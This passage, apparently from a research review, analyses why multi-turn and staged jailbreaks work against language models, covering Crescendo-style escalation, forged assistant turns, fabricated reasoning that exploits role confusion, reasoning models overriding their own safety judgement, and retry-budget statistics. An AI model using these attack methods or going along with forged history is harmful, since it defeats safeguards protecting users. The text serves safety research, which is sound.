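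*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies jailbreaks by the weaknesses in training that they exploit. One category is mismatched generalisation, where a model can understand a kind of input that its safety training did not cover well. Another is competing objectives, such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The remaining categories are a lack of robustness and mixed attacks that exploit more than one weakness. This kind of classification can suggest what developers should fix, but it depends on knowing why an attack works, which is disputed for staged prompts.

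*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups jailbreaks into seven families by their main mechanism, including impersonation, persuasion and encoding. The taxonomy is meant to help detect jailbreaks and draws partly on attacks from a red-teaming challenge, in which people tried to break a model's safeguards. A staged prompt's preamble might place it under impersonation, but that label would not indicate that the prompt also contains a fabricated answer.

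*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. It labels each attack only by its dominant mechanism, which makes it easier to state what the benchmark covered. It tests only single-turn attacks, defined as one prompt and one response with nothing carried over. A staged conversation sent as one prompt would qualify if turns are counted by calls to the model, but perhaps not if they are counted by messages.

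The eight open models tested gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of requests with a jailbreak. The benchmark did not include interactive attacks, so a low rate of unsafe responses on it would not show that a model can withstand them.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) classifies attacks along four overlapping dimensions: using multi-turn interaction, optimising individual tokens, changing the meaning or framing of a prompt, and exploiting a model's access to tools. An attack can therefore be classed as multi-turn and also as using role-play or encoding, with no need to decide which feature matters most.

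The same survey recommends that researchers who test multi-turn attacks report the maximum number of turns and whether they reset the conversation between attempts. They should also state whether the attacker could see hidden signals from the safety system, and whether success meant one harmful answer or a completed harmful task.

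## Three explanations of why a staged conversation works

A staged prompt, an interactive attack and a dialogue pasted into one message can contain nearly the same words. Researchers disagree about which feature of them gets the model to answer. Some think a conversation weakens refusals in a way that a single request cannot. Others think the division into messages is incidental. A third group thinks these attacks work because models give weight to text that looks like their own earlier answer.

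### A conversation as its own attack surface

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, an interactive attack that opens with a general question and escalates by referring to the model's replies. It relies on the ordinary use of earlier messages to interpret the latest one. If the last message in the soup chat had only asked "How much is too much?", the model would have had to work out the ingredient from the earlier messages. An attacker can likewise leave the sensitive part of a request to the context, so that the last message contains little to refuse.

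*Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest early version of the argument. Each token a model generates depends on all the text before it, so an attacker who shapes the earlier conversation also influences the next answer. Most previous jailbreaks did not use this context and relied on the request alone. Cheng and colleagues first ask a few questions that are as harmless as possible but move towards the goal, so that the conversation is already on the subject and looks safe when they make the request.

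The preliminary questions have to be relevant. In a small test with 15 requests on a Llama 2 model, the attack succeeded 87.6% of the time with related questions, but 13.3% of the time when two unrelated questions came before a reworded request.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested how earlier turns affect a model's internal representation of a harmful answer. They took the final harmful answer from each of five successful Crescendo conversations and gave it to the model with different numbers of the preceding turns. The answer stayed the same, so any change in its representation had to come from the context. They used classifiers trained on these representations to distinguish harmful from benign text. As they included more of the conversation, the classifiers tended to mark fewer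 of the answer's tokens as harmful. The number usually fell sharply when they went from no preceding turns to one.

The study suggests that no single message has an explicitly harmful context, so the model keeps processing the exchange as benign until it has everything it needs for a harmful answer. It also warns that the classifiers, trained on single-turn examples, may have picked up some other difference between those examples and long conversations. The study covered two versions of one small Llama 3 model.

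Safety training could leave this gap open if its examples are mostly single requests. One of the two versions had circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. In earlier tests, single-turn attacks that were new to this defence succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) describes a similar gap in models that process both images and text. Those trained on single-turn data looked safe on isolated requests but failed much more often in conversations. Training on conversations improved safety in both settings.

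Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most general version of the argument in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They treat the dialogue history as a "state transition operator", meaning that each exchange moves the model closer to refusing or further from it. To test this, they kept the final question fixed and changed what came before it. Shuffling the earlier scenes reduced compliance even though their content stayed the same. Cutting some of the scenes also reduced it.

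Another of their measurements fits a gradual process less well. In a Llama 3 model, an internal signal associated with refusal fell from 2.35 for the original request to 0.13 after the first turn of the attack and about −0.01 by the third. About 94% of the fall came at the first turn, which also softened the request and gave the model a role. Li, Zhang and colleagues accept that a jailbreak doesn't need gradual erosion. But if a strong opening accounts for most of the effect, a single message might also succeed.

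*SEMA*, a paper by Feng, Liu and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, calls single-turn attacks "merely a special case" of multi-turn ones. Its attacking model plans all its messages without seeing the target's answers. On this account, a sequence of messages is dangerous even if the attacker never adapts to the replies.

### Steps as packaging

The packaging explanation draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact about token prediction. A chat model receives any conversation as one sequence, so a conversation that produces a harmful answer is already a single text that does so. Pasting the dialogue into one user message changes little except the control tokens between the turns, so separate messages are essential only if those tokens account for much of the effect.

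Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) make this case most directly in *One-Shot is Enough*. They used fixed rules to combine the user's messages from successful multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages, which often worked about as well as the originals. They argue that a well-designed single message can concentrate the manipulative cues, even though a step-by-step conversation might seem to give a model more chances to slip up.

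If so, something else has to explain why multi-turn attacks often score higher in published comparisons. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points to how much an attacker can search. With more turns and retries, an attacker can recover from refusals, abandon an approach that isn't working and try another.

The circuit breaker results illustrate how large this effect could be. Each automated Crescendo attack could use up to ten turns and ten backtracks, so the target might give as many as 20 answers in what counted as one attempt. Suppose a one-step jailbreak has a 3.8% chance of success per try. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries is

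1 − (1 − 0.038)²⁰ ≈ 0.54

That is almost exactly Crescendo's success rate. The close match is luck, because the two sets of tests used different requests, many conversations probably needed fewer than 20 answers, and repeated tries at one request are not really independent. Still, extra tries alone could produce a gap as large as the one between 3.8% and 54.2%, so that gap is weak evidence that conversation has a special effect.

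Wording can also matter more than the number of messages. In the comparison by Li, Zhang and colleagues, a single-turn attack that disguises the request as code succeeded on 70.5% of requests to GPT-4o, while the multi-turn attack Crescendo succeeded on 46.0%.

If using several messages helps in itself, an attacker trained by trial and error should learn to do it. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) tested this by training one AI agent to get another to break its rules. On the hardest tasks, success during training peaked at 77.4% for an attacker with up to three turns and 73.1% for one with a single turn. The single-turn attacker could write much longer messages, but it also settled on short ones of about 70 tokens. The paper concludes that a single, direct instruction worked best. However, three turns leave little room for the slow escalation that Crescendo uses.

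The packaging explanation implies that a suitable single text exists but doesn't explain how an attacker would find it. Ha and colleagues began with 537 conversations in which people had already jailbroken a model. Those people may have needed the conversation to discover what worked, even if the result later fitted into one message.

Retries also cannot easily explain the results for *SEMA*, which had an average success rate of 80.1% across three target models with one attempt at each request and no feedback from the target. Its attacker was trained extensively beforehand, though, so some of the searching may have happened during training.

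### Misplaced trust in the record

Russinovich and Salem (2025) argue in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* that attackers don't need elaborate prompts or a long exchange. Many systems trust the conversation history that the caller supplies, so an attacker can replace the real exchanges that Crescendo needs with a fabricated assistant turn that seems ready to help, followed by a short reply.

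The argument depends on a model continuing from what appear to be its own earlier answers. This is normally useful, since a chatbot that ignored its last answer would be hard to talk to. But after an answer that agrees to help, a refusal is a less natural continuation. An earlier refusal should likewise make later compliance less likely, and Li, Zhang and colleagues did find that adding a refusal to the history reduced later compliance.

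Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that a model may not need a role label to treat text as coming from that role. They trained classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical web text under different role labels, so the classifiers could learn only what the labels changed. They then applied the classifiers to an ordinary chat about gardening that included the model's reasoning. When they put the entire chat under the user label, the classifiers still assigned text written in the style of reasoning an average 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and 2% of being user text, which means the style outweighed the label.

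To test whether this confusion affects safety, Ye and colleagues added fabricated reasoning to harmful requests, all within a single user message. Absurd justifications succeeded about as often as plausible ones, at 60% and 63%. When another model rephrased the reasoning to keep the argument but remove the target model's usual style, success fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that the apparent source of the text mattered more than the quality of the argument. They believe that fabricated assistant answers earlier in a conversation exploit the same confusion, but they tested fabricated reasoning and user commands, not fabricated answers.

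The record explanation therefore has two versions. Russinovich and Salem focus on the conversation history that a caller supplies, where a fabricated answer has the assistant label. Ye and colleagues focus on text that sounds like the model, whatever its label. A staged prompt sent as separate messages can exploit both the label and the style, while one typed into a single message can exploit only the style.

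Crescendo is an awkward case for this explanation because it works without any forgery. One possible reply is that the attacker gets the model to write the incriminating record itself, which then has the same effect as a forged one. That is plausible, but it comes close to saying only that context matters. To remain a separate explanation, it has to claim that words affect the model more when they appear to be its own than when they appear to be the user's.

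### What each explanation predicts

Three tests could help distinguish the explanations: rewriting a dialogue as one message, giving all attacks the same query budget, and replacing a real earlier answer with a forged one. In the rewriting test, a researcher can keep the model's earlier answers or, as Ha and colleagues did, leave them out. In the forgery test, the forged answer has to differ from the real one, because otherwise the model receives the same input and no explanation can predict a change.

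The predictions below follow from the arguments, though their proponents did not state all of them in advance.

| Test | Conversation as its own attack surface | Steps as packaging | Misplaced trust in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the dialogue as one message | Success falls, because the whole escalation arrives as a single request | Success stays about the same if the wording is as good, even without the earlier answers | Success falls without the earlier answers. With them, it depends on whether they still pass as the model's own |
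| Equalise the query budget | Multi-step jailbreaks keep a clear lead | Most of the lead disappears | Extra messages give no lead, but an earlier answer that agrees to help does |
| Replace a real earlier answer with a forged one | Little gain, and a loss if the forged answer interrupts the escalation | No more change than from any other rewording | Success stays the same or rises, because the forged answer can agree where the real one hesitated |

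The explanations differ most in their predictions about query budgets. If multi-step jailbreaks kept a large lead over one-step jailbreaks when both used the same number of calls and matched wording, the packaging explanation would be hard to defend. A small gain in the forgery test would be weak evidence, because a forged answer can also add useful information or make the request clearer. A researcher could control for this by giving the model the same sentences once as its own earlier answer and once as notes from the user. The packaging explanation predicts similar results in both cases, while the record explanation predicts more success when the sentences appear to be the model's own.

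### Where the explanations are compatible

Some of the same researchers contributed to more than one of these explanations. Russinovich and Salem helped create Crescendo before they argued that a forged history is enough, and both also worked on the study by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that context builds up over a conversation, but they also found that putting the whole conversation into one user message barely changed their measurements. Context can therefore matter a great deal even when it all arrives in a single message.

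The conversation and record explanations overlap when the model's own answers supply the context. Cheng and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, models tended to treat their own text as safer than harmful information from a user. Their attack also worked with answers taken from another model. Li, Zhang and colleagues replace refusals in the conversation history with harmless answers that the target model never gave, so their attack combines a real conversation with a partly forged record.

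The conversation and packaging explanations can both be right if the first explains how attackers find a jailbreak and the second explains why the finished text works. An attacker might need ten exchanges to learn which framing a model accepts, then send that framing to the same model in one message.

Different attacks may also work for different reasons. A Crescendo attacker hides the aim until late in the conversation, which gives the context time to shift. The staged prompt from the 2023 ChatGPT study never escalates, so the conversation explanation hardly applies to it. The study's results fit both the record explanation, that the prompt works because of the fabricated acceptance, and the packaging explanation, that it works because of better wording, including the invitation to guess.

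## Is the attack a form of chain-of-thought prompting?

Li and colleagues traced their staged prompt to chain-of-thought prompting, crediting the "magic power" of the phrase "Let's think step by step", and two later surveys repeated the connection. But the two methods resemble each other only slightly. If they worked in the same way, that would provide a fourth explanation of staging, in which the extra messages help a model reach a forbidden answer much as written steps help it work out a sum.

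### Why written steps help

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the method with a school problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have? Before asking, they showed the model a similar problem about tennis balls together with its answer. When that example gave only the final number, the model answered 27, which is wrong. When the example included its working, the model wrote out its own working and got the right answer:

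23 − 20 = 3

3 + 6 = 9

Without the working, the model has to get from the question to the answer in one go. With the working, the 3 is already in the text when the model reaches the second line, and all that remains is to add 6. If x is the question, r the written steps and a the answer, then

p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

The method helps because of the second factor. Good steps make the right answer much more probable than the question alone does, but a wrong step can make a wrong answer more probable.

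Wei and colleagues tested simpler explanations for why chain-of-thought prompting works. To see whether the model just needs the extra computation of producing more tokens, they had it write a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. It did about as well as with no steps. To see whether the worked examples only help the model access relevant knowledge, they moved the reasoning after the answer, and the result was again about the same as with no steps. Writing only the equation helped with problems of one or two steps but not much with GSM8K, a set of harder school problems. So the content of the steps matters, and the steps have to come before the answer.

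They also read a sample of one model's solutions. Of the 50 with the right final answer, all but two had sound reasoning, and those two reached the answer by luck. Of the 50 with the wrong answer, 46% had reasoning that was almost correct except for a small mistake, such as an arithmetic error or one missing step.

With chain-of-thought prompting, models well below about 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did without it. The gains were largest on complicated problems and tiny or negative on the easiest set, where each problem takes a single step.

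Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that worked examples aren't essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. Then they sent all of that text back to the model with a short request for the final answer. One version of GPT-3 went from 17.7% to 78.7% correct on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Adding the phrase takes less effort than writing good examples, but eight worked examples with reasoning did better still, at 93.0% and 48.7%. On two sets of commonsense questions, the phrase brought no clear gain.

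### What the staged prompt shares with it

Both methods rely on the effect of earlier text on a model's answer. In the apple problem, the model continues from an intermediate result of 3, and in the staged prompt it continues from an apparent agreement to play a role without restrictions. Both also put a step between the opening and the answer. Li and colleagues split their attack into accepting the role and answering the question, so the model doesn't have to do both at once.

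The first of these similarities is not specific to chain-of-thought prompting, because every prompt works by changing the text that the model continues. A polite opening, a list of examples and a change of language all do this. Chain-of-thought prompting is distinctive because the intermediate text contains some of the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The fabricated reply in the staged prompt only asserts consent, by stating that the special mode is on. It contains no fact about the person whose address the attacker wants and doesn't rule out any wrong address.

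Kojima and colleagues call their second prompt "self-augmented" because it contains a passage that the same model has just generated. In the staged prompt, the attacker writes the corresponding passage. Oddly, this makes the plain jailbreak more like "Let's think step by step", since ChatGPT generates its own reply to the preamble, although that reply isn't reasoning.

The difference is easy to write down. Let j be the preamble, c the reply to it, q the question and y the event that the model gives an address. Leaving aside the invitation to guess, the chance of an address with the plain jailbreak is

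Σ p(c | j) · p(y | j, c, q)

where the sum runs over all the replies that the model might give. With the staged prompt it is p(y | j, c\*, q), where c\* is the reply that the attacker chose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model accepts the role 60% of the time. After accepting, it gives an address in 80% of cases, and after hesitating, in 5%. The plain jailbreak then gets an address 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 50% of the time, while the staged prompt gets one 80% of the time. The attacker has gained 30 points by removing the chance of an unhelpful reply, and the model has reasoned no more than before.

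The task in that study also required little reasoning. Recalling an email address doesn't take several steps, and Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues both found that chain-of-thought prompting brings small or no gains on questions that don't. An address that follows a company's naming rule is a partial exception, since a model can infer the rule and then apply it. But the staged prompt only requested a guess, which if anything encourages the model to skip those steps.

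The results fit this reading. Staging got ChatGPT to give many more faculty addresses but no more correct ones, whereas writing out the steps in arithmetic raises the share of correct answers. Li and colleagues could also have borrowed a test from the ablations by Wei and colleagues, replacing the fabricated acceptance with neutral text of the same length, as Wei and colleagues did with the dots. If ChatGPT had still answered as often, the acceptance itself would have contributed nothing.

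### Majority voting is the closer borrowing

The majority vote in the ChatGPT study does resemble the voting that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had introduced for chain-of-thought prompting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*.

Their method, self-consistency, starts from the observation that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. They sampled 40 solutions to each problem at random, ignored the reasoning and counted the final answers:

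chosen answer = the a for which the most samples i have aᵢ = a

With PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on GSM8K to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single chain of thought in which the model always took the most probable next token. A much smaller model's accuracy rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to solutions that the model rated as more probable. The best such weighting did about as well as a plain count, because the model rated right and wrong solutions as almost equally probable.

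A vote among several sampled answers can be right even when most of the individual answers are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right 30% of the time and whose errors are diverse. Suppose its errors are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, each coming up 10% of the time. The most common answer among five samples, with ties broken at random, is then right about 43% of the time, and among 40 samples it is right roughly 90% of the time. But if a single wrong answer came up 40% of the time, adding samples would make the vote more likely to choose that answer.

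Self-consistency requires answers that a program can compare, so Wang and colleagues limit it to problems with a fixed set of possible answers. It suits email addresses because two addresses either match or don't. Pages of harmful instructions differ in wording, so counting votes for them would first require a definition of agreement. The technique therefore applies to extracting short facts but not to most of what jailbreak researchers test.

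Even the vote borrows only partly from self-consistency. Li and colleagues cite the self-consistency paper where they introduce chain-of-thought prompting but not where they describe their vote. Their samples contain no reasoning, so the vote cannot combine different lines of reasoning and can only find the address that the model produces most often. They also sampled at random, so a single answer could miss that address by chance. Part of the improvement on the frequent Enron addresses may come from removing this noise, in which case one call without random sampling might have achieved much of it, though the study did not test this.

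### Later claims of the same descent

Both surveys repeat the comparison without examining it or discussing what ChatGPT reasoned about. Cui and colleagues write that request contextualising borrows the idea of breaking a task into several steps from chain-of-thought prompting, and they equate those steps with rounds of conversation. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* says only, in one sentence, that models' ability to reason step by step inspired the attack.

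Ramesh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreak Attack Sequences on Large Language Models*, claim the same inspiration and cite the same three 2022 papers. In their attack, Sequence of Context, the target model actually answers a series of messages meant to weaken its safeguards gradually. They use "step" to mean a call to the model, whereas Li and colleagues used it to mean a message in the input.

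| Method | Who writes the text before the final answer | What that text does |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | The model, after the question | Works out part of the answer |
| Plain jailbreak | The attacker, except for one real reply by the model | Sets up a role |
| Staged prompt | The attacker | Sets up a role and asserts that the model accepts it |
| Sequence of Context | The attacker and the model in turn | Changes the context of the request |

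The comparison fits some interactive attacks better than the staged prompt. In Crescendo, the model's earlier answers can supply material for the final one, as the 3 does for the 9. However, the attacker chooses the steps, whereas in chain-of-thought prompting the model finds them itself. Sequence of Context is less like chain-of-thought prompting, because it claims that the messages shift the setting of a request, which doesn't solve any part of it.

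More recent classifications separate multi-turn escalation from attacks that exploit a model's reasoning. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey that now covers work up to 2026, lists multi-turn escalation among handwritten attacks and puts "reasoning-exploiting attacks" in a separate family. It also lists defences that use reasoning. By then, many models reasoned before answering, whether or not the user asked them to.

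### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before giving a final answer. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) lists DeepSeek-R1, Claude, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o-series as examples. A single call to such a model can include both a staged prompt and a genuine chain of thought. The model reasons after reading the attacker's text and before answering, so its reasoning might help it detect the attack or might build on the attack.

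*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes the broad hypothesis that models become safer if they can deliberate before responding. The mechanism would be the same as in the apple problem. Once a model has written that a request is harmful, that sentence is part of the text it continues, so a refusal should be more likely to follow. A model that answers immediately has to refuse from its first words, when a forged acceptance may be making it more likely to comply.

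The evidence is mixed on whether thinking makes models safer. *The Cost of Thinking* tested nine models on AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, and reports that thinking increased jailbreak risk. It covered open models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families and closed models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao. This is a fair range, but it includes no models from American companies and none released after 2025.

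A higher success rate with thinking switched on can also have two causes. The model may refuse less often, or it may refuse just as often but give fuller answers when it complies. A judge that scores answers on how specific and convincing they are would count more of those fuller answers as successes. Only the first cause would mean that reasoning weakens refusal. The second is still dangerous, because a more useful answer to a harmful request is more harmful, but it would call for a different remedy.

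*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) finds that many unsafe answers come from models that correctly recognised the risk, then wrote further reasoning steps that overrode it. The paper calls this self-jailbreak. It resembles the arithmetic in which one slip spoiled a nearly correct series of steps, except that here the model had already reached the right conclusion. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cites a paper by Yong and Bach, which makes the related claim that models can reason themselves out of their safety training after further training on harmless reasoning tasks.

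Another result places the failure at the very end of the model's thinking. According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, a 2025 study of models' internal representations found that many poorly aligned reasoning models correctly identify harmful prompts and keep a strong intention to refuse through most of their thinking. A score for that intention then falls sharply near the last tokens before the answer. This drop could be an internal sign of the same failure, if the overriding step comes late. Or the reasoning may be sound throughout and the answer may depart from it. In that case, more deliberation wouldn't help much, because the model would have reached the right judgement and not acted on it.

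The evidence does not show that reasoning is bad for safety in general. If a model recognises the risk before it goes wrong, further training could strengthen that recognition. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* trained models against the steps that caused the failures. Safety improved on several benchmarks, and reasoning performance stayed comparable. The result is encouraging but not settled, because the paper did not test much larger models and relied on a language model as judge.

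Defenders can also inspect a model's written reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes ReasoningShield, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that researchers trained on 8,000 pairs of prompts and reasoning to look for harm in both the reasoning and the final answer. Thought-Aligner, a system for agents, replaces risky thoughts with more cautious ones before the agent acts on them. Both systems depend on the written reasoning being related to what the model does next. Wei and colleagues called a chain of thought a window into the model's behaviour, but from the start they left open how far it reveals the computation behind an answer.

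Another weakness of reasoning as a safeguard is that models have treated text imitating their reasoning as their own. Reasoning before answering helps only if the model gives weight to that reasoning, and the model will give the same weight to an attacker's text that it treats as its own.

None of these results directly shows how reasoning affects a model's response to a staged prompt of the 2023 kind. A simple experiment would send the prompt to one model with thinking on and off, with and without the fabricated acceptance. If reasoning works as a check, the acceptance should raise the attack's success rate less when thinking is on, because the model can then reason that the acceptance doesn't oblige it to comply. If the acceptance raises the rate as much or more, the model is probably using it as a premise in its reasoning.

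## Does spreading a request over several messages add anything?

Interactive attacks are a better test of the effect of conversation than the staged prompt, and they often have higher success rates than one-step jailbreaks. But a longer conversation also gives the attacker more tries, and many studies change the attacker, the requests or the judge along with the number of messages.

### Five turns or five tries

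Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025), in *AutoAdv*, report that their attack succeeded much more often when it could use several turns. Against a small Llama 3.1 model, it succeeded on 86% of requests with up to five turns and on 35% with one.

In this attack, one language model disguises a harmful request and sends it to the target, and another judges the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacking model reads the answer and writes a new message in the same conversation. The attack stops at the first success or when it runs out of turns. The 86% is therefore the share of requests for which one of up to five attempts succeeded, so each extra turn also gives the attack another attempt.

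Suppose the attacker had instead sent up to five unconnected messages, each with a 35% chance of success. The chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.35)⁵ ≈ 0.88

That is slightly higher than the rate for the conversation. The conversation may still have added something, because the formula assumes that every request has the same 35% chance per try, and some requests are harder than others. If half the requests had a 60% chance per try and the other half 10%, the first try would still succeed 35% of the time. After five tries, the attacker would have succeeded on 99% of the easy requests and 41% of the hard ones, or 70% overall.

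More generally, let pᵢ be the chance of success per try on request i, n the number of requests and p̄ the average of all the pᵢ. Then

(1/n) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)ᵏ

The left side is the expected success rate within k tries. It equals the right side only if all requests are equally difficult or k is 1. If difficulty varies as much as possible, 35% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, so retries add nothing. Retries alone could therefore have produced any rate from 35% to 88%, and the conversation could have contributed between 0 and 51 percentage points.

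Data from other studies suggest that the true figure lies well inside that range. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several collections of scripted jailbreak conversations up to ten times each in *MultiBreak*. One older collection succeeded 34.0% of the time on the first run against a Qwen model and 56.4% within five runs, while the formula gives 87%. Another rose from 38.3% to 78.1% within five runs against a Gemini model, while the formula gives 91%.

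If the requests in Reddy and colleagues' test varied in difficulty to a similar degree, retries alone would have raised the success rate to between 55% and 80%. The conversation would then account for roughly 5 to 30 percentage points. This is a loose estimate, since the requests, targets and judges differ. Their attacker also wrote a new message after each failure, which probably helps more than repeating an old one.

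The formula for independent tries can be nearly right or badly wrong within one study. In *David vs. Goliath*, an untrained attacker succeeded on 1.7% of tries and solved 15.0% of tasks within ten tries, close to the formula's 15.8%. After training, the attacker succeeded on 67.0% of tries but solved only 80.4% of tasks within ten, while the formula gives more than 99.9%. It needed only 1.3 tries on average for the tasks it could solve, so further tries added little.

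Reddy and colleagues attribute their gain to gradual steering and defences that weaken over a long exchange. In a fairer comparison, the same attacker would send five newly written messages, each in a separate conversation. The attacker could still read each refusal before writing the next message, but the target would not see earlier refusals. Separate conversations might even work better than a single one, since Li, Zhang and colleagues found that a refusal in the history makes later compliance less likely.

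### Comparisons at one attempt

Counting only the first attempt at each jailbreak removes some of the advantage of retries. Song and colleagues compared first attempts using their own collection of 10,389 conversations of two to six user messages each. The target answers every message, but the attacker's messages are fixed in advance and cannot be adapted to the answers.

A separate program wrote one-message jailbreaks for the same harmful goals. The multi-turn conversations succeeded more often, and the difference grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where the one-message jailbreaks did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

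However, the comparison is biased in favour of the conversations. Song and colleagues built their collection by testing candidates on several open models and keeping those with a success rate of at least 75%. The one-message jailbreaks came from a different generator, apparently without this selection. Choosing the five categories with the lowest one-message scores also exaggerates the gap, because some of those scores will have been low by chance.

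In a smaller test that avoids the selection, Song and colleagues took 50 harmful requests unlike those in their collection and used their trained generators to turn them into conversations.

| Target model | Original request, one message | Conversation of 2–6 turns | Conversation of 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
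| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gains were between 3 and 13 points, and longer conversations were not consistently better than shorter ones. There were only 50 requests, so a rate of 8% means four successes. The single messages were the original requests, while a trained attacker wrote the conversations, so some of the gain could come from better wording, which might have helped a single message too.

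The choice of judge makes small differences even harder to interpret. On the DeepSeek model, the full collection had a success rate of 83.3% according to one automated judge and 26.6% according to another. People who checked a sample of that model's answers agreed with the first judge 77% of the time, but that judge had labeled 60% of the harmless answers as harmful. They agreed with the second only 13% of the time, because it had missed most of the harmful answers.

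Feng and colleagues scored only the last answer in both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, because a conversation would otherwise give the judge several answers in which to find a success. Their attacker, which also plans its messages in advance, had the highest success rate at one attempt among the methods they compared, so retries during the test cannot explain its lead.

### Dialogues rewritten as single messages

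Ha and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nathaniel Li and others in which human testers using multi-turn jailbreaks against a defence called Cygnet succeeded 70.4% of the time, while several automated single-turn attacks scored 0%. But the testers were skilled and might also have written better single messages than the programs did, so the difference may not be due only to the number of messages.

Ha and colleagues took 537 conversations from the same 2024 research and rewrote them as single messages. They tried three layouts, all of which left out the model's answers, and compared the results with those of the original conversations on four models.

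| Target model | Original conversation | Each single-message version | Best of the three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |

Ha and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the single messages beat the conversations on every model, by 3.6 to 17.5 points. For each conversation, that column uses whichever of the three single-message versions got the most harmful answer. This gives the attacker three tries with single messages and one with the conversation, which the researchers acknowledge is a best case.

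The individual versions give a fairer comparison. Of their 12 results, six were higher than the original conversation's and six were lower, with an average gain of 1.8 points. All three versions did better than the conversation on Mistral and worse on Llama. This is roughly what the packaging explanation predicts, and hard to reconcile with the idea that a request loses most of its effectiveness when sent in a single message.

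Conversations do better under a stricter standard. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the main results count a score of 0.25 or higher as a success. If only a perfect score counts, 10 of the 12 single-message results were worse than the conversation. On GPT-4o mini, the success rate was 31.7% for the conversation and between 15.6% and 22.9% for the single messages. Conversations may produce answers that are more harmful, even when they don't produce many more successes. The single messages may also have scored lower because one response had to deal with all the questions in the conversation, which left less room for the last one.

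The scoring could also have favored the single messages. The judge saw only the last answer in a conversation, while the response to a single message could include material that would have appeared in an earlier answer if the request had been spread over several messages.

The test also provides little evidence about how much an attacker gains by reacting to a model's answers. The human testers had adapted their messages to the answers they received, but Ha and colleagues reused those messages on other models. An attacker who could react to the new models might have done better than these fixed conversations.

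### An attacker free to choose

*David vs. Goliath* reported success rates that peaked at 73.1% with one turn and 77.4% with up to three. Each attacker was trained to find whatever worked best within its limit, but only the three-turn attacker could react to the target's answers. An attack succeeded if the target agent carried out a forbidden action, which software could check directly, so a lenient judge could not have inflated either rate.

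The 4.3-point gap may be due to chance. It comes from one training run per attacker, and a peak rate partly reflects random variation during the run. The result is still evidence against a large benefit from extra turns in this setting, since the three-turn attacker could use them.

This result may not hold for other targets, however. The researchers trained the attackers against a Qwen model. Without further training, the one-turn attacker succeeded on 56.0% of tries against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on only 0.3% against GPT-5 Nano and none against Claude 3 Haiku. The attacker had apparently learned to exploit a weakness that only some models share. Using several messages might help more against a model without that weakness.

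### Budgets and judges

*MT-JailBench* measured how much the success of multi-turn attacks depends on the query budget and the judge. It tested five attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, using 159 harmful requests and two query budgets. The larger budget followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 calls to the target model. The smaller budget allowed at most ten calls, with up to three retries per turn and no restarts.

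Conversations could have at most five turns under both budgets, so the larger budget allowed more retries and fresh starts, not longer conversations.

The researchers also compared the judge that each attack normally uses with a stricter rule, under which three different judges had to agree that an answer was a success. These are the results for GPT-4o:

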